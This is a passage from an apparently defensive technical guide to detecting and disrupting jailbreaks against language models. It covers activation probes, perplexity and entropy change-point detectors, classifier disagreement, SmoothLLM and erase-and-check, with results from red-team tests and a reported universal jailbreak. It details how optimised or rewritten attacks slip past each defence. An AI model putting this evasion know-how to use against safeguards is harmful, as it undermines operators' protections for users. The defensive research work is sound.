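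Training gaps also remain, and the choice of averaging matters a lot. Kramár and colleagues compared several probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. The first three columns show the share of attacks each detector missed, and the last shows the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

| Detector | Attack inside a long prompt | Known jailbreaks | Attack rewritten as a story | Harmless long prompts |
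|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The first probe failed on long prompts because it averaged the scores of all the tokens. Long prompts from ordinary traffic in this test averaged over 900,000 tokens. If 50 tokens in such a prompt score +10 and all the others score −1, the average rises only from −1 to −0.9994. Taking the highest average over any short window fixes this, but a long prompt has many windows in which harmless text might score high. Guards that scan many windows have the same problem. The third probe, which learns how much weight to give each token within a window, largely avoids both faults.

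The probe's results on known jailbreaks are encouraging for detecting altered text, since that set includes prompts with changes such as appended suffixes. It did much worse when another model had turned the attack into a story. The known jailbreaks were public, and nobody had tuned them to this probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop adaptive attacks. Passing the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

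Many operators also cannot use probes. Customers of a hosted model normally cannot access its activations, so only the developer can add a probe. An operator who runs an open model can train one, but will probably have to retrain it whenever the model changes.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to reassemble a scattered question and disguise its answer has less capacity left to answer correctly. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

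Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. An attacker using the first method would get mostly wrong answers and might not be able to tell which were right.

This protection is limited, because an attacker can choose the second method or look for a better one. An attacker may also need only a few correct facts, and can ask again. As models improve, half of a new model's advantage may help an attacker more than all of an old model's. The figures come from two attacks on one model. Neither used a disguise that can only be understood from the prompt, so it is unknown how much of the advantage an attacker would lose by using a tulip-style code.

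### Later tests and system cards

Government testers in the United States and Britain tried several versions of Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on harmful questions that the search had not used. The finding may not apply to every later version, but it confirms that a bounty programme that turns up few problems is weak evidence of safety.

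Computer Weekly reports that the institute found a way past every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

Anthropic used the same two-stage design for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the first stage screens the model's activations for cyber misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision. When the safeguards trigger in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

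Within days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the method exposed only routine security work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. That percentage covers one known method and doesn't indicate how many others exist. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by the end of June.

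Fable 5's false alarms were partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it widened that margin for this model. Some of that caution proved unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers interrupted 5% of one benchmark for the model of that name, down from 42%, with little change in measured robustness. Operators who rely on a vendor's classifiers should therefore measure false alarms again after each update, using messages from their own applications.

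## Detecting optimised suffixes

Exchange classifiers and probes classify a message or reply by what it is about. An attacker can evade them by optimising a suffix against the guard as well as the protected model. Suffix detectors instead check for statistical traces of the optimisation, such as improbable token sequences, whatever the topic of the request.

### Why early suffixes looked like noise

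The search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 scored suffixes only by how likely they made the model to begin a compliant answer. Readability did not improve the score, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, so the resulting suffixes were usually gibberish.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried rewarding fluency as well as attack success. As they gave fluency more weight, the attack got worse, until it did less well than a harmful request with no suffix. They noted that better search methods might change this. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, describe several newer methods that produce readable suffixes and still work. A search limited to fluent text still has many words to choose from.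 After "I left my umbrella", the words "at", "in", "on", "behind" and "with" all read naturally, and one of them may also help the attack.

### Perplexity, and how a long prompt hides a suffix

The first detectors measured perplexity. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, a language model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) ).

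Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "My umbrella is wet" the probabilities 1/10, 1/50, 1/2 and 1/10. Their product is 1/10,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. If the last word were "seven", with a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity would be about 56.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to apply this measure to about 1,400 prompts produced with the original search. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts, especially very short ones, scored ten times higher than the attacks. The best single threshold was about 1,000, and a small change can push ordinary text past it. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

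Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. A suffix makes a prompt longer, so a short prompt with a high perplexity is probably harmless. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because these were in normal English.

Long prompts cause the opposite problem because perplexity is an average. The table shows the effect of adding a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 to ordinary text with a perplexity of 10.

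| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity in any ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 316 | 10,000 |
| 180 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 980 | 11.5 | 10,000 |

The last column shows windowed perplexity, which flags a prompt if any short window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. This is the same remedy as for probe scores.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on the original suffixes. At most 1% of the attacks got past the plain filter and none got past the windowed one. Averaged over five scoring models, the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. As *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out, perplexities from different models are not comparable, so an operator who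 changes the scoring model has to choose the threshold again.

Neither version helps much against attacks written in plain sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested a perplexity filter against three automated attacks that hide instructions in data the model reads. The attacks succeeded 65%, 98% and almost 100% of the time, even though nobody had tuned them to the filter. The characters-per-token filter for encoded text has the same limitation, because a readable suffix splits into tokens normally.

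### Adding up small changes

A fluent suffix may contain no single improbable stretch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty instead. They measure it by entropy, which at position *t* is

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every possible next token *v*.

Entropy depends on how many plausible next tokens there were, unlike perplexity, which depends on how probable the actual tokens were. If two tokens are equally likely and all others impossible, the entropy is 0.69. With 100 equally likely tokens, it is 4.6. A search for fluent suffixes benefits from having many plausible tokens to choose from, so a readable suffix may still raise the entropy.

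The detector is a version of CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a test from 1954 for monitoring a continuous process. It works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy at every token of the system prompt, which is the operator's fixed set of instructions.
2. Take the median of these values as the normal level, μ. For the normal spread, σ, take the median distance from μ and multiply it by 1.48.
3. Convert each entropy in the user's message to *Z*ₜ = (*H*ₜ − μ)/σ, so that 0 is normal and 1 is one unit of spread above normal.
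4. Keep a running total that cannot fall below zero: *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ).
5. Raise an alarm when *W*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*.
6. Estimate that the suffix began just after the total was last at zero.

Here is an invented message of eight tokens, with *h* = 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
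| *W* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes at token 8, and the estimated start of the suffix is token 5. No single value is remarkable, but four above-normal values in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. The calculation needs no training and adds almost no compute, because the model already produces the token probabilities it uses. Customers of a hosted model often don't have access to those probabilities, so they often can't run it.

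### How well the change-point detector works

For each of six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the test used 1,012 attacks from five search methods and 1,012 harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Half were multilingual questions and half were instructions. Each cell in the table gives F1, the combined measure of precision and recall used earlier for PDF detectors, followed by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt.

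| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

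The matching guaranteed that whole-prompt perplexity would do no better than chance, so this result is little guide to how it would perform on ordinary traffic. A detector that flagged every prompt would also get an F1 of 0.67, since half the prompts are attacks. Relative to that baseline, the change-point detector's lead over windowed perplexity is substantial on the Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B, and small or absent on the other three.

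The change-point detector's lead also depends on knowing the attacks in advance. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using four search methods and tested on the fifth, the average F1 was 0.47 for the change-point detector and 0.48 for windowed perplexity. Both scores are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. Windowed perplexity was also given its best window size each time. Still, on this evidence, an operator who expects new kinds of suffix has little reason to prefer either detector.

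Entropy may matter less than the running total. On Llama-2-7B, applying the same running total to each token's improbability gave an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. Scoring tokens one at a time gave 0.73 and 0.70, so most of the improvement comes from adding up small deviations. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

The detector is much better than windowed perplexity at finding where a suffix is. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which every alarm fell inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were harmless. For windowed perplexity, that share was 17% to 46%, depending on the window size. Many of its other alarms came from windows that straddled the start of the suffix. An accurate location lets a reviewer or a second guard examine the suspicious part separately from the request.

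### Deciding when to call a guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the detector as the first stage of a cascade, in front of two versions of Llama Guard that took about half a second per prompt. They tested it on 17,297 prompts, including 724 suffix attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the detector avoided 22.3% of calls to the first version and 16.7% of calls to the second. A higher threshold avoided 42.2% and 33.8% with the same rounded F1. The best windowed filters avoided 18.2% and 13.5%.

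With the first version, the higher threshold lowered recall from 85% to 82%, which meant about 22 more missed attacks, and raised precision from 77% to 81%.

A bigger problem is that the test contained only suffix attacks and harmless prompts. Harmful requests in plain English have no suffix, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that such requests have much the same entropy as harmless ones. Under this arrangement, many of these harmful requests would skip the guard, leaving refusal training as the only protection. It would be safer to run the usual guard on every prompt and use the detector to choose which ones get an additional check.

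### Comparing two classifiers

A suffix that fools one classifier may not fool another. If the shop's main guard gives a message an umbrella score of 0.02 and a second guard gives it 0.91, the difference is reason to suspect that someone has targeted the first guard.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran a suffix search against a small DeBERTa classifier on 100 harmful prompts. Afterwards, the classifier scored 49 of them as safe, including two it had already scored as safe before the attack. Leong then compared its scores with those of other classifiers the search had not targeted, and set each alarm to trigger above a difference in scores that only 5% of clean inputs exceeded.

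With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, the alarm caught 37 of the 49 (75.5%). Random suffixes of the same length set it off for only 6 of 49, so it was not just reacting to gibberish. Text-Moderation caught 46, and the two together caught 48. Text-Moderation has the same architecture as the target and Llama Guard doesn't, so its better result is surprising if the benefit comes from combining differently built classifiers. Leong found no clear effect of architecture, although four models are too few to rule one out. The successful second classifiers were alike in that the attacker had not optimised against them.

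Leong distinguishes four levels of attacker knowledge:

| What the attacker knows or does | Result |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the second classifier | alarm on 48 of 49 prompts, with two extra classifiers |
| Knows it exists but has no access to it | alarm on 46 of 49, with the best single one |
| Has the weights of both and attacks both | attack failed on 9 of 20 |
| Also tries to keep the two scores close | attack failed on 14 of 20, but only 3 of 10 with another pair |

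The rows can't all be compared directly. The first two use the same 49 prompts, and their results differ because of the number of classifiers. The last two count failed attacks rather than alarms, and use versions of a larger DeBERTa model. Some prompts in the third row had scored as safe before the attack. Of the 13 that both classifiers had first scored as unsafe, the attack fooled both on 6.

The last row looks better for the defender than the third because having to keep the scores close can hinder the attacker. If the second classifier's score stays near 1, every reduction in the first classifier's score widens the gap. In 9 of the 14 failures, the first score stalled at about 0.75, which is still unsafe. An attacker with a different objective might avoid this.

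Different tokenisers might also make it harder to fool two classifiers at once. Leong took 100 random token sequences from DeBERTa's tokeniser and found that Llama Guard's needed 1.73 times as many tokens for the same text, so 20 tokens became about 35. Changing one token for DeBERTa could therefore move several token boundaries for Llama Guard and undo progress against it. In a separate test, none of 50 suffixes that fooled DeBERTa fooled Llama Guard. But Leong did not test whether the difference in tokenisers caused this, and it can't explain the strong result for Text-Moderation, which presumably shares DeBERTa's tokeniser.

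A general-purpose language model can also act as the second classifier. GPT-4o mini flagged 83.7% of the 49 prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. Reasoning models can fail in this role because they use up part of their output allowance before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Leong's software initially replaced the missing scores with a default value, which concealed the failure, so an empty reply should count as a skipped check.

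### What to do with a flag

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 contain an optimised suffix, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 |

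Of the 10,089 flagged prompts, 90 (0.9%) are attacks. If the service blocked every flagged prompt, it would turn away about 111 legitimate users for each attack it stopped. Reviewing the flagged prompts by hand at one minute each would take 168 hours.

Escalating flagged prompts to a second check is more reasonable. At half a second per call, a guard like the ones in the cascade test could check all 10,089 prompts in less than an hour and a half. If this check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 81 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts remain flagged, so about 45% of the flags are attacks. Real errors overlap, so the true share would probably be lower. People can review the remaining prompts, or the service can block them. An operator could also send the escalated prompts through a defence that randomises the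 input.

The change-point detector is much less precise than the one in this example. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, it caught 83–84% of attacks and flagged 18–29% of harmless prompts, depending on how the researchers chose the harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 20%, it would flag about 200,000 of the million. Logging flagged prompts is the sensible default for such a detector, unless the operator can run that many extra guard calls. Operators can use the log later, for example to check whether the same strange ending appeared in messages from several accounts.

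The calculation also depends on how common attacks are. In the stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% were attacks. At that rate, if a detector caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, about 80% of its flags would be correct. A service under heavy attack might reasonably block flagged prompts temporarily.

Leong proposes similar rules for when the two classifiers disagree. If the main classifier scores an input as safe but the second scores it at 0.99 or higher, the system escalates the input as suspected evasion. If the second score is between 0.5 and 0.99, a person reviews the input. Leong calls these rules triage heuristics, and nobody has yet validated them in deployment. Inputs that score high on the main classifier and low on the second need neither step, because the main classifier already blocks them.

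### Code, names and less common languages

Perplexity filters raise more false alarms for some users than for others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short prompts that contained program code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Specialist text can also have high perplexity. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), genuine financial documents had a higher average perplexity than the planted ones, so a filter would have flagged the wrong documents.

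These studies give no separate rates for names, but a windowed filter is likely to flag them by mistake. If a customer asks the shop to send an umbrella to rural Wales, the surname, village and postcode may fill a whole ten-token window, and all three are improbable in GPT-2's training text. Averaging over the whole message would stop the filter flagging the address, but would also make it miss a suffix.

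The change-point detector is less likely than windowed perplexity to flag harmless text just because it is improbable. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with perplexities typically three times those of the fluent attacks, the change-point detector flagged 18% of them and windowed perplexity flagged 99%. However, they left Swahili and Finnish out of that test because of extreme tokenisation effects, so the detector's false positive rate in those languages is unknown. It may also flag harmless prompts in which entropy rises and stays high, such as an English question followed by a list of names.

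Operators should set thresholds using their own traffic. Leong studied a monitor that raises an alarm when the overall distribution of a classifier's scores changes. Its false alarm rate was 4.3% on the uniform prompts used to calibrate it and 23.4% on a mixture that included code, fiction and longer conversations. Recalibrating on a representative sample reduced the rate to 2.6%.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide a group of users whose messages are constantly flagged. An operator could set separate thresholds for code and for each major language, but an attacker might then place a suffix inside a code block, where the threshold is looser. The operator can avoid this problem by keeping one threshold and sending flagged messages to a guard that handles the language well. A false alarm then briefly delays the user's request instead of causing a refusal.

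## Disrupting suffixes by randomising the input

A defender who can't reliably detect a suffix may still be able to disable it. Optimisation tunes a suffix to one exact sequence of tokens, so a few random changes may stop it working, while an ordinary request usually keeps its meaning. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that unaltered early suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model, and about half the time on Llama 2. After random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters, the success rate fell below 1% for at least one kind of change.

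The defender doesn't know where a suffix starts, or whether there is one, and so has to treat the whole prompt as suspect. This causes most of the drawbacks below.

### Random retokenisation

The mildest method changes only the token boundaries. Jain and colleagues tested it with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges while the tokeniser encodes a prompt. With the toy merges from the first section, skipping merge 3 turns "raining" from rain·ing into ra·in·ing, and skipping merge 4 turns it into rain·in·g. The spelling stays the same, but the model receives the suffix as different tokens from those the search found.

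Random retokenisation takes a single model call, the same as using no defence. However, the operator must be able to give the model tokens directly, which customers of hosted models often can't do. Quality also drops because models process random tokenisations less well than canonical ones, although training on random segmentations might reduce that loss. Jain and colleagues list perplexity filtering and paraphrasing as promising, but don't include retokenisation.

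### How SmoothLLM votes

SmoothLLM changes the characters themselves, and does so several times over:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, alter a random *q*% of the characters, by replacing them, inserting new ones after them, or overwriting one continuous stretch.
3. Send every copy to the model.
4. Judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
5. Take a majority vote, with ties counting as safe, and return a random reply from the winning side.

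At *q* = 10%, each copy of "Which umbrella should I buy?" has two altered characters, so one might read "Which umbr7lla should I bqy?"

The defence needs *N* model calls per prompt instead of one. In the original tests, replacing characters in more than six copies reduced the suffixes' success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna, partly because a tie counts as safe, so the attack had to work on both copies. SmoothLLM was less effective against readable jailbreaks written by another language model, only halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

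Robey and colleagues also designed new suffixes to defeat SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than the old ones. But they optimised the new suffixes against a simplified stand-in that averages over tokens rather than altered prompts, so a better adaptive attack may exist.

Altering the input also makes answers to ordinary prompts worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% of characters altered lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. To limit this, the paper describes a variant that answers the unaltered prompt if at least one altered copy gets a safe reply. Implementing that rule as written would be unsafe, because altered copies of a suffix attack usually do get safe replies, and the model would then answer the unaltered attack. The paper reports good robustness for the variant, so its software presumably used a different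 rule. A safer rule would refuse if the model refuses most copies, and answer the unaltered prompt otherwise.

### When a majority helps

Suppose each altered copy stops the attack with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of 11 copies means at least six, so the vote stops the attack with probability

Σ C(11, *t*) · 0.7ᵗ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵗ ≈ 0.92, for *t* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of 11. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting probability.

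| Chance that one copy stops the attack | 1 copy | 11 copies | 51 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 7% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely. At 0.4, the operator pays for 11 calls and gets less protection than from one.

The independence assumption is also too generous. SmoothLLM draws the random changes independently, but all the copies contain the same request and suffix and go to the same model. Some attacks are therefore harder to break than others in every copy. Suppose the average of 0.7 comes from two equally common kinds of attack, one that a copy stops with probability 0.95 and one that it stops with probability 0.45. A majority vote over eleven copies stops nearly all of the first kind but only 37% of the second, or 68% overall, which is slightly worse than the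 70% stopped by a single copy.

### What SmoothLLM's certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a defence works against every attack of a stated kind. SmoothLLM's certificate covers suffixes that are "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Take a prompt of *m* characters, of which *s* belong to the suffix, and suppose SmoothLLM replaces *M* characters in each copy. The chance that one copy stops the attack is

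α = Σ [C(*s*, *i*) · C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*)] · *P*(*i*, *k*), for *i* from *k* to the smaller of *M* and *s*.

The part in square brackets is the chance that exactly *i* of the replaced characters fall in the suffix. *P*(*i*, *k*) is the chance that at least *k* of those *i* replacements differ from the originals. The certificate then puts α into the vote calculation above. (The paper prints C(*M*, *i*) as the first factor, which must be a slip, because the probabilities would not add up to 1.)

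The average Llama 2 attack in the study had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At *q* = 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16, and about nine of these land in the suffix. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the formula gives:

| *k* | α | Majority of 11 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 23% |
| 12 | 0.09 | under 0.1% |

Robey and colleagues plot the guarantee for *k* = 2, 5 and 8, where it looks strong, but it falls sharply when *k* is just above 8. Raising *q* would restore it but further degrade ordinary answers.

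An operator also can't know *k* for a suffix that nobody has seen, and real suffixes are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM. The original certificate doesn't cover a fluent rewording of the request, because the rewording has no separate suffix to damage.

The proof also assumes that damage to the request itself is harmless, and this assumption matters more here. SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt, but the definition of *k*-unstable describes only what happens when the suffix changes.

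### Erase-and-check

The erase-and-check method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) is deterministic and makes no assumptions about how fragile a suffix is. It runs a guard on the prompt, then removes the last token and runs the guard again, repeating this until it has removed *d* tokens. If the guard flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

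If the guard flags a request *P*, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag *P* followed by any suffix of up to *d* tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is *P*. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the guard's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which anyone can measure without running an attack. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the guard and 100% with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier tested on only 120 requests.

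The method can also cover tokens that an attacker adds elsewhere, but the number of guard calls grows quickly. These are the maximum numbers for a 40-token prompt with *d* = 20:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

Harmless prompts need the most calls, because the check stops early only when the guard flags something. Shortening a harmless prompt can also make it look harmful. In the shop that forbids talk of umbrellas, "Tell me about umbrella organisations" becomes a forbidden request without its last word. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce such errors. For suffixes, the complete method labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

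A faster version checks a random selection of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of attacks that used suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. This version has no certified guarantee, and the attacks targeted the classifier without the erasure step.

The certificate for the full method doesn't cover suffixes longer than *d*, requests that the guard misses in their plain form, or changes to the request itself, such as a fluent rewording, a broken word or an encoding. Token boundaries leave a smaller gap. If "umbrellas" is a single token and the attacker types a suffix beginning with "s" directly after "umbrella", no shortened version ends in "umbrella". Erasing one character at a time would close this gap but require several times as many calls.

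### Two denominators for one defence

Li and colleagues retested SmoothLLM in 2026 on five newer models, using ten copies of each prompt and replacing 10% of the characters in each copy. They used the same 200 harmful requests and random text changes as in their retraining tests, rather than optimised suffixes, so the retest shows how SmoothLLM handles altered text but is not a replication of the 2023 result.

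Li and colleagues ran SmoothLLM only on requests that the undefended model had refused in their original form. Llama refused 180, and the attack then got past SmoothLLM on 10 of them (5.6%). They also give a rate out of all 200 requests, counting the 20 that Llama had not refused as failures of the defence, which makes 30 out of 200 (15.0%). Mistral had refused only 104, so its rate rises from 21 out of 104 (20.2%) to 117 out of 200 (58.5%).

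| Model | SmoothLLM, refused requests only | SmoothLLM, all 200 | Best preference training | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.2% | 58.5% | 28.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.4% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 4.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.8% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The first column of results leaves out the requests that the model was already answering, while the last two columns use all 200 requests. Going by the first column, SmoothLLM beats preference training on all five models (the paper's text reports three, but its own figures give five). Going by the second, preference training does better on every model except Llama, because the requests that the model was already answering all count against SmoothLLM.

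Neither comparison is fair. The rate for refused requests measures how often SmoothLLM loses a refusal the model would otherwise have made, but it excludes the remaining requests. The rate for all 200 is calculated as if SmoothLLM would have failed on every request it never processed. It also seems to count some harmless replies as successful attacks. On undefended Mistral, the judge found harmful replies to only 70 requests, yet the calculation adds 96 failures before counting SmoothLLM's own. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller denominator to the original paper, but Robey and colleagues define their success rate over every attack, and their algorithm alters every prompt.

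If SmoothLLM had processed all 200 requests, the attack success rate on Llama would have been between 5% (10 failures) and 15% (30 failures). Even the upper figure is well below the 35.5% for preference training. On Mistral the range is 10.5% to 58.5%, so we can't tell from this test whether SmoothLLM helped.

### How noise can weaken a refusal

Random changes damage the request as well as the suffix. If each character has a 10% chance of replacement, all eight letters of "umbrella" stay unchanged in an average of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of copies. The word is altered in the other 57%, so the defence itself can cause the fragmentation that weakens refusals.

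Li and colleagues measured the effect on 50 prompts using the logit gap, which is positive when the model leans towards refusing. On Qwen-2.5, the gap averaged +9.9 before alteration. Among the altered copies, it averaged +8.9 for those the model refused and −0.5 for those it answered. The majority vote blocked only half the prompts on Qwen-2.5, compared with 88% on Llama.

SmoothLLM also reduced over-refusal on four of the five models, for example from 11.2% to 7.2% on Mistral. Li and colleagues attribute this to the vote, which outweighs occasional mistaken refusals. Another possibility is that noise weakens all refusals, correct or mistaken.

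Rewording the input instead of changing its characters could avoid broken words. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off of character-level changes unfavourable and proposes transformations that preserve meaning. The operator then has to trust the rewording program to keep the details of the request.

### When the extra calls are worth it

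Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM favours the defender, because the original search needs about 256,000 model calls to produce one suffix. But the defender has to make extra calls for every prompt. At ten per prompt, the defender's total passes the attacker's after 25,600 prompts. Kumar and colleagues also note that a single suffix can work on several requests and models.

SmoothLLM makes more sense when it runs only on prompts that a detector has flagged. If the detector flags 1% of traffic and each flagged prompt takes 11 calls instead of one, the average rises to 1.1 calls per prompt. If it flags 20%, the average is 3. Jain and colleagues recommend the same pairing for methods that rewrite the input, since a false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

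Before adopting SmoothLLM, an operator should compare it with a second guard. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the attack success rate with Llama Guard 3 was within SmoothLLM's possible range on Llama and below it on Mistral, and the guard needs only one extra call to a model of similar size. SmoothLLM is a reasonable addition if suffixes still get past that guard and the protected model keeps refusing harmful requests after random changes. It is a poor choice for code, order numbers and addresses, where one wrong character can change the answer. Erase-and-check suits short prompts and a small, accurate guard, but it only handles text added at the end or in a single block.

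## Testing whether the gaps are closed

Suppose the shop that forbids talk of umbrellas has added a normaliser, a decoder, a guard and a document renderer. Before relying on them, it needs an acceptance test, with pass conditions that it sets in advance. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down what an attacker can see and do.
2. Test each component by itself.
3. Test the whole pipeline.
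4. Have adaptive attackers try to break it.
5. Measure the harm to legitimate users.
6. Repeat the tests after any change of model, tokeniser, parser or hosting route.

### The attacker's access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access an attacker may have to a model: its weights and internal values, its output with probabilities or scores, or its output alone. A customer in the shop's chat window sees only the assistant's replies. But if the shop's guard is an open model, the same customer can download and study it in full. The operator should therefore record an attacker's level of access to each component separately.

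The record should also state how many attempts an attacker can make and which inputs they control, such as chat messages, uploaded files or web pages that the assistant reads. It is safest to assume that attackers can tell which safeguard stopped them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, cite work by Hackett and Garraghan in which an outsider used clues such as response time to distinguish blocks by the guard from the model's own refusals, with an F1 score of 0.98.

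### Component tests and pipeline tests

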